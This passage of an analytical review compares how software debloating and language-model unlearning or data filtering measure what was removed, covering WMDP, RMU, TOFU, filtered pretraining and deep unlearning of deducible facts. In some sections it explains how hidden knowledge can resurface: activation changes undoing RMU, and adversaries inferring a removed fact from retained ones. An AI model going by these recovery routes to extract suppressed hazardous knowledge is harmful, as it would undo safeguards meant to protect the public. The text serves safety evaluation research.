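Brown and Pande acknowledge these gaps and do not present the four measures as comprehensive. The measures are better proxies for the attacker's effort than the gadget count, but none of them involves building an attack or timing how long an expert would need to build one.

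### Ten tools on 20 programs

In 2024, Brown and colleagues presented a comparison of ten debloating tools on 20 programs, which Bilal and colleagues describe as the largest to date. On average, expressivity and gadget quality changed little. Locality clearly improved because debloating moved or altered the gadgets, which broke attacks written for the original programs. The only other routine benefit was a smaller file. Running time and memory use hardly changed, as one would expect if the removed code had seldom run.

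The average change in vulnerability can be small even when individual programs change a lot, because increases in some can cancel out decreases in others. The earlier results for libcurl and the Unix utilities show how much individual cases can differ. But an administrator who has to choose a tool before seeing the result has little reason to expect it to leave an attacker with fewer abilities.

The debloated program passed tests of the functions it was supposed to keep in only 42.5% of the 200 attempts. Excluding the simplest programs, the success rate was 22%. Only 26 attempts produced a program that Brown and colleagues considered sound. In 20 of these, the tool removed code that no user needs, such as library functions that the program never calls. In the other six, it removed features that some users want and others do not.

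A program can also lose many gadgets and still contain the feature the user asked the tool to remove. None of the four gadget measures would show this, because they cover only the gadgets in the finished program.

### Needed code removed and unneeded code kept

Checking whether a tool removed the right code requires knowing which code it should have removed. When Bilal and colleagues tested eight tools on 11 programs in 2026, two of the researchers independently worked this out for each program. Their agreement averaged about 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest value was 0.84, for chown.

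With the resulting reference versions, Bilal and colleagues could measure two kinds of error:

false removal = needed code that the tool removed ÷ all needed code

false retention = unneeded code that the tool kept ÷ all unneeded code

The two rates separate mistakes that a single removal percentage mixes together. A tool can bring false retention down to zero by deleting everything, and false removal down to zero by deleting nothing. The average results were as follows:

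| Tool | How it decides what to keep | Unit | False removal | False retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHISEL | Test cases | Lines | 73% | 10% |
| BLADE | Test cases | Lines | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | Test cases | Lines | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Test cases and analysis of the code | Lines | 29% | 57% |
| TRIMMER | Analysis of the code | Functions | 6% | 66% |
| LMCAS | Analysis of the code | Functions | 5% | 85% |
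| OCCAM | Analysis of the code | Functions | 0% | 80% |

The figures for lines and functions are not directly comparable, and some tools failed to finish on some programs. Bilal and colleagues could not calculate rates for the eighth tool, RAZOR, because it works on compiled programs and they could not reliably match its output to the reference versions. Still, the tools that rely on test cases clearly delete much of the code the program needs, while those that analyse the code without running it leave most of the unneeded functions in place.

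Results for the text editor sed show that a removal percentage can be badly misleading. Bilal and colleagues chose to keep the option that runs a script, and a script may use almost any feature of sed, so 92% of the lines were necessary. BLADE removed 94% of the necessary lines and 96% of the rest, which implies that it deleted about 94% of the whole program. A perfect tool would have deleted only the unnecessary 8%, so a score based on the amount of code removed would be more than ten times as high for BLADE as for the perfect tool.

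The same problem affects the comparison on chown. In the study by Bilal and colleagues, CHISEL removed 84% of the lines that chown needed and kept 3% of the lines it did not need. About half of the lines that CHISEL deleted should have stayed. Brown and Pande used a different specification, so this figure does not apply exactly to their experiment. But it suggests that CHISEL's gadget count, and perhaps its expressivity, may be low partly because it deleted code that users need.

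False removals can also create new security problems. In uniq, a utility that filters out repeated lines, three tools deleted the code that ends the program after an invalid command, so the debloated program could enter an infinite loop. While debloating rm, which deletes files, BLADE removed a check that stops the program from following references to the current and parent folders. When BLADE then ran its test cases, the altered program deleted a folder of essential system programs from BLADE's container (an isolated software environment).

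Removing only part of a feature can also be dangerous, and may do more damage than leaving it intact or removing it entirely. CovA reduced the compression program gzip to a version that should only decompress files, but left part of the compression code behind. If a user asked this version to compress a file, it could delete the original without creating a compressed copy.

### Counting known vulnerabilities instead

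The strongest evidence in favour of debloating comes from web applications. In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) studied four widely used applications written in PHP: the database tool phpMyAdmin, the wiki software MediaWiki, the online shop Magento and the blogging software WordPress. They recorded which code ran while they followed 46 online tutorials, clicked and typed at random, crawled the pages automatically and ran a vulnerability scanner. They then deleted the code that had not run, at first only whole files and then individual functions as well.

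The researchers had located the lines of code responsible for 69 publicly known vulnerabilities. Deleting unused files removed 13 of these vulnerabilities, and also deleting unused functions brought the total to 27, or 39%. They counted a vulnerability as removed only if all its associated code was gone, so the true number may be higher. As a check, they tried eight working attacks on the debloated applications, and four no longer worked.

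This benefit does not depend on which gadgets remain. If the faulty code is gone, an attacker cannot use that fault to get into the program, though another fault may still let them in.

Amin Azad and colleagues also found that removing code helped against a type of code-reuse attack that affects PHP. An attacker who can supply a manipulated object to an application may be able to chain pieces of its existing code, much as an attacker chains gadgets in a compiled program. Three of the applications included external packages with a total of six publicly known chains. Deleting unused files eliminated four of them, and deleting unused functions eliminated all six.

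Debloating may work better here partly because of how PHP runs. The researchers replaced each deleted function with a placeholder that stops the application, and no compiler rearranged the instructions around it. Debloating should therefore not create new gadgets through recompilation, the problem that undermines the count in compiled programs. However, the researchers checked only that the six known chains were gone and did not search the remaining code for new ones, so an attacker might still be able to build one.

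The amount of deleted code was again a poor guide to the benefit. Deleting unused files removed 64.5% of the code in one version of Magento, but only one of eight known vulnerabilities across the two versions studied. Amin Azad and colleagues note that 15% of the files removed from the larger version were test files, which attackers usually cannot reach. They consider the number of exploitable vulnerabilities removed a more realistic measure than lines of code.

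The number of removed vulnerabilities is not an ideal measure either. Developers usually fix a vulnerability once it is known, so users who install updates are already protected from it. They would benefit mainly from removing vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Past vulnerabilities may indicate where those are, but the connection is uncertain.

The result also depends heavily on where the known faults are. Deleting unused functions removed 12 of 20 vulnerabilities in phpMyAdmin but only two of 20 in WordPress, where most were in core code that every user needs. Faults in cryptographic code survived for the same reason. Different user habits would also leave different code in place. Amin Azad and colleagues acknowledge that real users might need functions that the tests never triggered, in which case an administrator would have to restore some of the deleted code and perhaps some of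 the vulnerabilities with it.

*Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* covers more than known vulnerabilities by running CodeChecker, a tool that searches source code for likely faults, before and after debloating. This can reveal unreported faults and faults that debloating introduced. But the number of warnings does not show how many of the faults an attacker could exploit.

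## What is counted when a capability is removed from a language model

Nobody has a list of the dangerous knowledge in a language model's weights, so researchers who remove some of it usually count test questions that the model no longer answers correctly, forget-set examples that it no longer reproduces, or documents that they left out of its training data. The first two counts measure the model's behavior, and the third measures a change to its training data. Researchers can also count single facts, neurons or weights, but those counts have their own problems.

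### A test of nearby knowledge

Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop.

The test is a proxy because Li and colleagues could not publish questions about the most dangerous information without spreading it. Instead, they asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is a component of it. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, so they asked about components like these that have mainly offensive uses. Specialists worked out the stages of an attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. At least two experts from different organisations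 checked every question.

Li and colleagues expected that removing knowledge of the components would make a model less dangerous. But an attacker may find a substitute for a missing component, just as they may for a missing gadget.

They also think a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. But they think a low score means the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much. Any removal figure based on this test depends on that claim about low scores.

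Losses on the public test seem to extend to more dangerous knowledge. While the test was being written, 122 biology questions were set aside as too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr-7B scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. But this result comes from one model and one unlearning method, and the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones.

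### How RMU lowered the scores

That experiment used the researchers' own unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model reads text, each layer produces numbers called activations, which the next layer processes. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces unusually large activations in a fixed random direction, and later layers can hardly use these activations. It also penalises any change in the activations that ordinary Wikipedia text produces.

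For biology, the forget set consisted of the scientific papers that the test questions were based on. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions themselves, because they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it.

The table shows accuracy before and after RMU on three open-weight models of the time. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
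|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These results were much better than those of earlier methods. SCRUB, for example, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8%, and its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.43. After RMU, the conversation score was still 7.10. Average MMLU accuracy also changed little after RMU, but Zephyr did much worse in the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU removes too much.

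### Turning test scores into a share removed

Zephyr's biology score fell by 32.5 percentage points, or 51% of its original accuracy. The share is larger if the fall is divided, as in Che and colleagues' unlearning score, by the distance between the original accuracy and the 25% expected from guessing:

share removed = (63.7 − 31.2) ÷ (63.7 − 25) ≈ 84%

The same calculation, which makes no deduction for lost general ability, gives 89% for Yi-34B and 82% for Mixtral.

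To see what the 84% counts, suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is

accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

and so

k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

On this assumption, Zephyr knew about 52% of the answers on the public biology test before RMU and 8% afterwards. The test has 1,273 questions, so the number of known answers fell from about 657 to 105, or by 84%. That percentage is a share of the test questions Zephyr could answer beforehand, not of the whole test or of everything dangerous it knew. In cybersecurity, the share removed was almost the same, at 83%, although Zephyr had known only about 25% of the answers.

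In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch without it. They reported that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while the models kept their beneficial capabilities.

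The accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model started 8.7 points above chance and lost 33% of that, or 9% of its original accuracy. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only the 33% might imagine a much larger change in the model's answers. The 33% is also sensitive to small errors because the model started so close to chance. The original score had a margin of error of 0.4 points, which alone would put the share removed anywhere between 30% and 36%.

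### Why a score at chance does not mean that nothing is left

Even a model that scores exactly 25% may retain some knowledge. On a test of 1,273 questions, it could easily know about 20 answers and guess slightly worse than average on the rest. The test also covers only a small part of a large field, and a low score is better evidence about knowledge in or near the papers in the forget set than about the rest of biology.

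A model that knows no biology but is good at taking tests can score well above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They also found that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 questions, almost a third of the test. At least one of the models had probably not memorised the answers, because its training data ended before the test came out.

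O'Brien and colleagues therefore also reported results for the 868 questions left after excluding these 405. In the final phase of training, the weak filter in the table removed fewer documents than the strong one.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

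By the calculation used for Zephyr, the strong filter removed 46% of the knowledge measured by the whole test, and the weak filter removed 42%. On the 868 remaining questions, the strong filter removed 47% and the weak filter 51%. These differences are small enough to be noise, so they are no reason to prefer either filter, but they show that the choice of questions can change which method appears to have removed more.

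The form of the questions matters even more. In another version of the test, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. The unfiltered model scored 36%, and the filtered models scored at about chance. A developer could therefore use the same models and largely the same questions to report that filtering removed either slightly less than half of the knowledge or nearly all of it. An evaluator who ran only the version without options might conclude that no knowledge was left, even though the filtered models still did clearly better than guessing when shown the options.

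A low score can also mean that the model still holds the knowledge but can't use it to answer. Li and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the activations of models treated with RMU. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but had not succeeded after 2,500 steps on the treated one.

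This was encouraging, but two questions are a very small sample. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers of the model. A later analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, supports that suspicion by showing that changing a treated model's internal activity restored much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

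Some unlearned models seem to react to particular words rather than lack the knowledge. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) took ordinary test questions and replaced wrong answer options with terms common in the forget set. In one example, a wrong option in an algebra question is the name of a viral protein. The correct answer is still there and the mathematics is no harder, but some unlearned models then answer incorrectly or at random. If a single biological term can make a model fail at algebra, its failures on biology questions are weak evidence that it no longer knows any biology.

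Hu and colleagues also combined a question that the models should no longer answer with an unrelated one that they should still answer. The models gave much less information about the unrelated question than when they received it alone. Standard tests miss this problem because they keep the two kinds of question separate, and Hu and colleagues argue that such tests make unlearning look more successful than it is.

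### Examples that the model no longer reproduces

An evaluator can use the forget set itself as the test, asking the model about each example and checking how much of the original answer it reproduces. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the original from 0 to 1. To get a removal figure, the evaluator then compares the amount reproduced with the size of the forget set.

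In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) set up an experiment with a complete forget set. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the models could not have learned about them from anything else.

Counting reproduced answers is misleading even with a complete inventory. Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 on ROUGE after learning about the authors, but it had scored 0.36 before that, presumably because the answers repeat words from the questions. A score of 0 would therefore be well below what ignorance alone produces. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several unlearning methods left models producing mostly nonsense, which scored far below the output of a model that had never learned the examples.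 A simple count of lost answers would rank these methods highest.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model may start to give wrong answers while still assigning the right answer the same probability as before, which Maini and colleagues call an "illusion of forgetting". If a model always declines to talk about an author, no one can tell from its replies whether the information is still there.

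### Comparison with a model that never learned the examples

Maini and colleagues proposed a measure called forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with a reference model instead of counting lost answers. The reference model learned only about the authors in the retain set, and successful unlearning should make the two models indistinguishable.

For each question in the forget set, they calculate a truth ratio:

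truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the correct answer

The ratio uses probabilities adjusted for answer length. It also uses a reworded version of the correct answer, because training raises the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A low ratio means the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than similar false ones, even if it no longer produces the original sentence.

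A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the ratios from the unlearned model and those from the reference model come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two distributions were the same. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence that the models differ.

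By this standard, all four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried failed. When a Llama model had to forget just two authors, forget quality never exceeded 0.01. On the larger forget sets, some models scored high but had become unusable. Later methods scored much higher. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports 0.99 for forgetting two authors, and *Stable Forgetting* (2025) reports about 0.9 through three successive forget requests.

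Forget quality has an advantage over a count because it penalises removing too much as well as too little. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), some models reached the maximum forget quality and then scored lower as unlearning continued. They had presumably become less like a model never trained on the authors being unlearned, whereas a count of lost answers would have stayed the same or improved.

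However, forget quality is a p-value, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the information is gone. It also depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions about two authors, the largest gap between the two distributions can reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 400 questions, a gap of about 10 points is enough. A high value on the smallest forget set is therefore fairly weak evidence that the models behave alike.

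The main practical obstacle is obtaining the reference model. Maini and colleagues could make one with little computing, because their models learned about the fictional authors in a short round of fine-tuning. For knowledge that a model picked up during its main training, a developer would need exact unlearning, which Hu and colleagues point out may be impossible without the original data. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are a rare approximation of a reference model for dangerous biology, and the researchers suggest using them to study unlearning. Training these fairly small models required a computing contract worth $476,000.

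### Documents left out of the training data

With data filtering, researchers can count what they removed. They usually divide the number of documents the filter rejected by the number in the whole collection. In the main phase of training, the strictest filter used by O'Brien and colleagues rejected 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million of 410 million.

The number of dangerous documents would be a more relevant denominator, but nobody knows it. O'Brien and colleagues estimated the filter's success using a smaller collection of labeled documents, where it caught about 98% of those with relevant dual-use content. Between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test collection.

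The 98% may be too high for the web as a whole. Most of the relevant documents in the test were scientific papers or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The filter's keywords came from papers in the same collection. A web page that describes the same material in everyday language might contain too few of the keywords for the filter to catch it.

The strictest filter can be said to have removed 8% of the documents, 98% of the relevant ones, or 46% of the knowledge measured by the multiple-choice test. None of these figures can be calculated from the others.

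The weak filter shows that the number of documents removed is only loosely related to a model's behaviour. It was identical to the strong filter during the main phase of training. In the shorter final phase, it removed 4.96% of the documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter, because a classifier put back those that looked harmless. The two models still did about equally well on the biology test. The extra documents removed by the strong filter probably contained little that mattered for the test, but they count as much as any others in the percentage removed.

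Developers seldom publish even the percentage of documents. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed companies' public statements in 2025 and found that several mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but the quoted passage contains no figure. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. Anthropic's 33% is more informative, but it describes test answers, not the amount of text removed.

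### How far these figures resemble a gadget count

As evidence of safety, unlearning researchers usually report a fall in test accuracy and a check that other abilities survived, not a count of the parts they removed. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still reports accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions of Li and colleagues alongside MMLU. *KUDA* (2026) combines several measures of the model's responses on TOFU into one score, forget efficacy. Unlike a gadget count, which tallies parts, these measures sample the model's behaviour.

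Sampling a language model's behaviour avoids one of the main faults of the gadget count, which falls even when a tool deletes only duplicates. A model may also have several ways to reach an answer, but its test score falls only when all of them fail on the question as asked. In this respect, test accuracy is closer to expressivity than to the gadget count.

When a model stops answering a test question, the knowledge may be gone or merely suppressed, and the score is the same in both cases. The score can therefore exaggerate the loss by including answers that the model could still give under other conditions. A gadget count doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker can no longer find a deleted gadget in that program, but it can exaggerate a loss by including duplicates.

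The two measures share some faults. Both give every item the same weight, and both depend on choices unrelated to the removal, such as compiler settings for gadgets and question format for models. Neither tests whether someone can carry out a harmful task from beginning to end. Multiple-choice questions test one piece of knowledge at a time, but Li and colleagues regard the ability to combine such pieces as a separate requirement for making a weapon.

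The number of filtered documents is more like the number of lines of source code deleted before compilation than a gadget count, because documents are the material a model is trained on, while gadgets are parts of the finished program. Amin Azad and colleagues found that the amount of deleted code was a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities removed from web applications. The similar scores of the strong and weak filters suggest that the number of filtered documents is also a poor guide to what a model can still answer, though this is a single comparison on one subject.

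## Removed facts that can be deduced from retained ones

A language model can lose a fact and still hold others from which anyone can deduce it. This is the closest published counterpart in AI to chaining gadgets, because an adversary recovers what was removed by combining parts that the developer left in place. The adversary needs only the lowest level of access, enough to ask the model for the retained facts, and then draws the conclusion.

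### Facts, rules and deductive closure

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, treat a model's knowledge as a set of facts. They write each fact as a triple of an object, a relation and another object. The triple (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Rules connect the facts, for example:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

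In words, if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure of a set of facts is those facts plus everything that follows from them under the rules. It includes conclusions that take several steps, since a deduced fact can be a premise for another deduction.

Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also contains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier. If the developer removes only the first fact, anyone who extracts the other two can still deduce it. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning.

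Deep unlearning requires that the target does not follow from what remains. Let K be the facts the model knew beforehand, U the facts that the method removed, R the rules, k the target and Ω the deductive closure. The method has deeply unlearned k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U means the facts in K that are not in U. In the example, the developer can achieve this by removing the target and the fact about Wyatt's father. Removing the fact about Camila's husband as well would also work, but the model would lose a fact unnecessarily.

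A minimal deep unlearning set contains no such unnecessary facts. Removing the whole set makes the target impossible to deduce, and putting back any member makes it possible again. If the model knows only these three facts, there are two minimal sets. One contains the target and the fact about the father, and the other contains the target and the fact about the husband.

### Why 90% recall is not 90% success

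Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed. Since there may be several minimal sets, they use the one that gives the method the highest score:

recall = maximum over all minimal sets M of (facts in M that the method removed ÷ facts in M)

Accuracy measures the damage to everything else, using the same minimal set:

accuracy = facts outside M that the model kept ÷ all facts outside M

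An ideal method scores 1 on both. The following table applies the formulas to the three facts about the Ross family.

| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Target still obtainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Target and father | 1 | 1 | No |
| Target, father and husband | 1 | 0 | No |
| Father and husband | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Any recall below 1 means that the target can still be deduced from the retained facts, even though recall looks like a measure of partial success. If a method has blocked every deduction, we can restore the facts it removed one at a time, leaving out only those whose return would make the target deducible again. The facts left out form a minimal set, because each must stay removed to block every deduction. The method removed them all, so its recall is 1.

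For example, suppose a target follows from any of nine separate pairs of facts, and no other route leads to it or to the facts in the pairs. Each minimal set then has ten members, the target and one fact from each pair. A method that removes the target and one fact from each of eight pairs has a recall of 90%, but anyone who obtains both facts in the ninth pair can still deduce the target. If the method had removed only the target, its recall would have been 10% and the target would have been just as deducible. The extra removals may still make the adversary's work harder, because they leave fewer routes to find, but recall does not measure how much harder.

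### Why minimal sets are hard to find

In this example, the developer can break each pair by removing either of its two facts, so there are 2⁹ = 512 minimal sets. Real cases are more complicated, because one fact may support several deductions and may itself follow from others. A minimal set is also not necessarily the smallest. Restoring any of its facts would make a deduction possible again, but a different set might block the same deductions with fewer removals.

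To calculate recall exactly, an evaluator must find the minimal set that best matches what the method removed. Wu and colleagues note that this can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore generate minimal sets at random. Their algorithm starts from the target, finds every way of deducing it, and picks one premise to remove from each. It repeats this for the premises it picked, in case those follow from other facts, and then puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. For more than half of the facts in their data, repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

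The sample may not include the best match, so the estimated recall can be lower than the true value but never higher. A method with an estimate of 0.9 may therefore have blocked every deduction. An estimate of 1 shows that the method has blocked every deduction, if the rules and the list of facts are complete.

### The 2024 experiment

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people and generated 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They wrote 48 rules for deducing family relationships from each other. They had considered using real facts but found existing databases too incomplete, sometimes listing one country as a neighbour of another but not the reverse.

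They fine-tuned four models until each had memorised all 700 facts, then used four methods to try to make the models forget 55 family relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the correct answer less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers that probability, but limits how far the model can drift from the original. The other two methods, task vector and Who's Harry Potter, fine-tune a copy of the model to overlearn the target fact, then shift the original in the opposite direction. Task vector shifts the model's weights, while Who's Harry Potter shifts its output probabilities.

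Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns. The table shows the average accuracy when this setting was strong enough to reach a recall of at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

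No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even at the best result, 0.77, the model lost about 160 other facts when researchers tried to remove one. The task is hard partly because deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten. A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient target, since it still leaves the fact deducible.

Superficial unlearning was much easier, since gradient ascent could make the models forget the target itself without a significant loss of accuracy. An evaluator who asked only about the target would have recorded a complete success.

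Unlearning mostly damaged facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 for family relationships. The Llama models did better than the two smaller models with every method except Who's Harry Potter. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the relations between facts better, so unlearning one fact spreads more readily to the facts that imply it. But the models also differ in age and training data, so size may not be the reason.

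The rules are a weak point. The rule in the Ross example would fail if Wyatt were Camila's stepson. Read literally, two of the paper's ten rules for deducing who is someone's child would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. This may be a misprint, but it shows how hard it is to write reliable rules even for families.

### When the remaining facts are only evidence

Outside such an artificial world, retained facts often make a removed fact probable without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. A meteorite can also leave a crater, so the retained facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but few people would doubt it.

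Wei and colleagues therefore replaced fixed rules with a judgement of how strongly the remaining facts support the target. They selected 200 real facts that each model knew, all taken from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia. Using the database as a guide, they asked the model about facts that might connect the target's two objects in up to three steps, and kept those it confirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how certainly someone could infer the target from these facts alone.

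Their measure of effectiveness is the relative fall in this rating, averaged over the targets:

effectiveness = (rating before − rating after) ÷ rating before

They also calculated effectiveness the conventional way, giving the judge only the model's confidence in the target. Including the related facts lowered measured effectiveness by at least 20% in most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format.

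One fact targeted for removal was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Wei and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty in bits, where 0 means complete confidence, and counted a fact as retained only at 1 bit or below. Unlearning raised the uncertainty about the target from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so by the conventional test it had been removed. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.51 bits) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.44 bits). The judge could infer the target from these two facts, even though the model's uncertainty about both had increased.

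The 20% figure needs care because many of the methods had hardly worked in the first place. In one setting, for example, SCRUB scored 0.037 on the conventional measure and −0.003 on the new one, which counts as a fall of 108%. In the 12 combinations where the conventional score was above 0.5, the fall was between 2% and 31%. Some of these falls were small partly because the method had also damaged much of the model's knowledge around the target. The model kept at least 80% of its answers about nearby facts unchanged in only two of the 12 combinations, where effectiveness fell from 0.70 to 0.53 and from 0.69 to 0.59.

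The result also depends on the judge. Wei and colleagues compared o4-mini's ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. When the ratings differed, the students had often overlooked routes to the target in collections of 50 to 100 facts, while the model had sometimes missed a multi-step inference. The judge may therefore miss routes that a more careful adversary would find.

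### Cutting the routes to a fact

A developer can try to remove the supporting facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The facts they tested come from the Harry Potter novels, which the models had probably encountered in training. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from Arthur Weasley being the father of both.

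Removing every supporting fact would block the known ways to deduce the target fact, but it would also destroy a great deal of harmless knowledge. Wang and colleagues instead treated the facts as a network, in which each fact links two objects, such as characters, and looked for a minimum cut. A minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no path between two chosen objects, here the two that the target fact connects. Each link's weight is the model's confidence in that fact, so the method tends to remove facts in which the model has less confidence. Computers can find minimum cuts efficiently, which avoids the NP-hard search, but the method works this way only because it treats every inference as a path from one object to the other.

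To find the paths, the researchers asked each model about the objects in the target, then about the objects it mentioned in reply, and so on. They also used a tool called the Jacobian lens to find objects that appeared in the model's internal activity but not in its answers. They found 828 usable paths in Gemma by questioning alone, and adding the lens raised the total to 1,376.

The researchers chose 100 target facts and compared three options: removing only the targets, the targets and all the supporting facts found, or the targets and the facts in the minimum cut. For Gemma, this meant removing 100, 639 and 232 facts, respectively. The table shows the results for one of five unlearning methods, a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts it should keep. Nearby knowledge is the share of unchanged answers to questions about other facts close to the target.

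| Facts removed | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby knowledge | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma brought the forgetting score close to its maximum of 1, but changed about 80% of the answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut preserved most of the nearby knowledge but achieved only about a third of the gain in forgetting. On Qwen, however, it achieved most of the gain with only a small loss of nearby knowledge.

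Some of this gain came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same size as the minimum cut, the forgetting score rose from 0.555 to 0.716. The minimum cut scored 0.883, so choosing the right facts accounts for about half of the total gain. With all five methods, the cut scored higher than the enlarged set but preserved less nearby knowledge.

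Removing only the target facts can even make them easier to deduce. The researchers repeated the Qwen experiment with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of additional weights. With three of the five methods, the forgetting score was negative, as low as −0.643, because the model became more confident in supporting facts. This resembles debloating that introduces new gadgets, although here the removal reinforced existing supporting facts instead of creating new ones. The minimum cut improved all five scores, but one remained slightly below zero.

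### How an average can hide an intact path

Wang and colleagues calculate the forgetting score by scoring each path, averaging over the paths to each target, and then averaging over the targets. A path counts as broken and scores 1 if the model gives a wrong answer about any fact on it or has no confidence in that fact. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact on the path.

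But an adversary needs only one path to infer a target. In their reference graph, a network of facts extracted from the novels, the researchers found 3,197 usable paths for Qwen, or about 32 per target. If a method broke 31 of a target's 32 paths, it would score 31 ÷ 32, or about 0.97, although someone could still infer the target from the remaining path.

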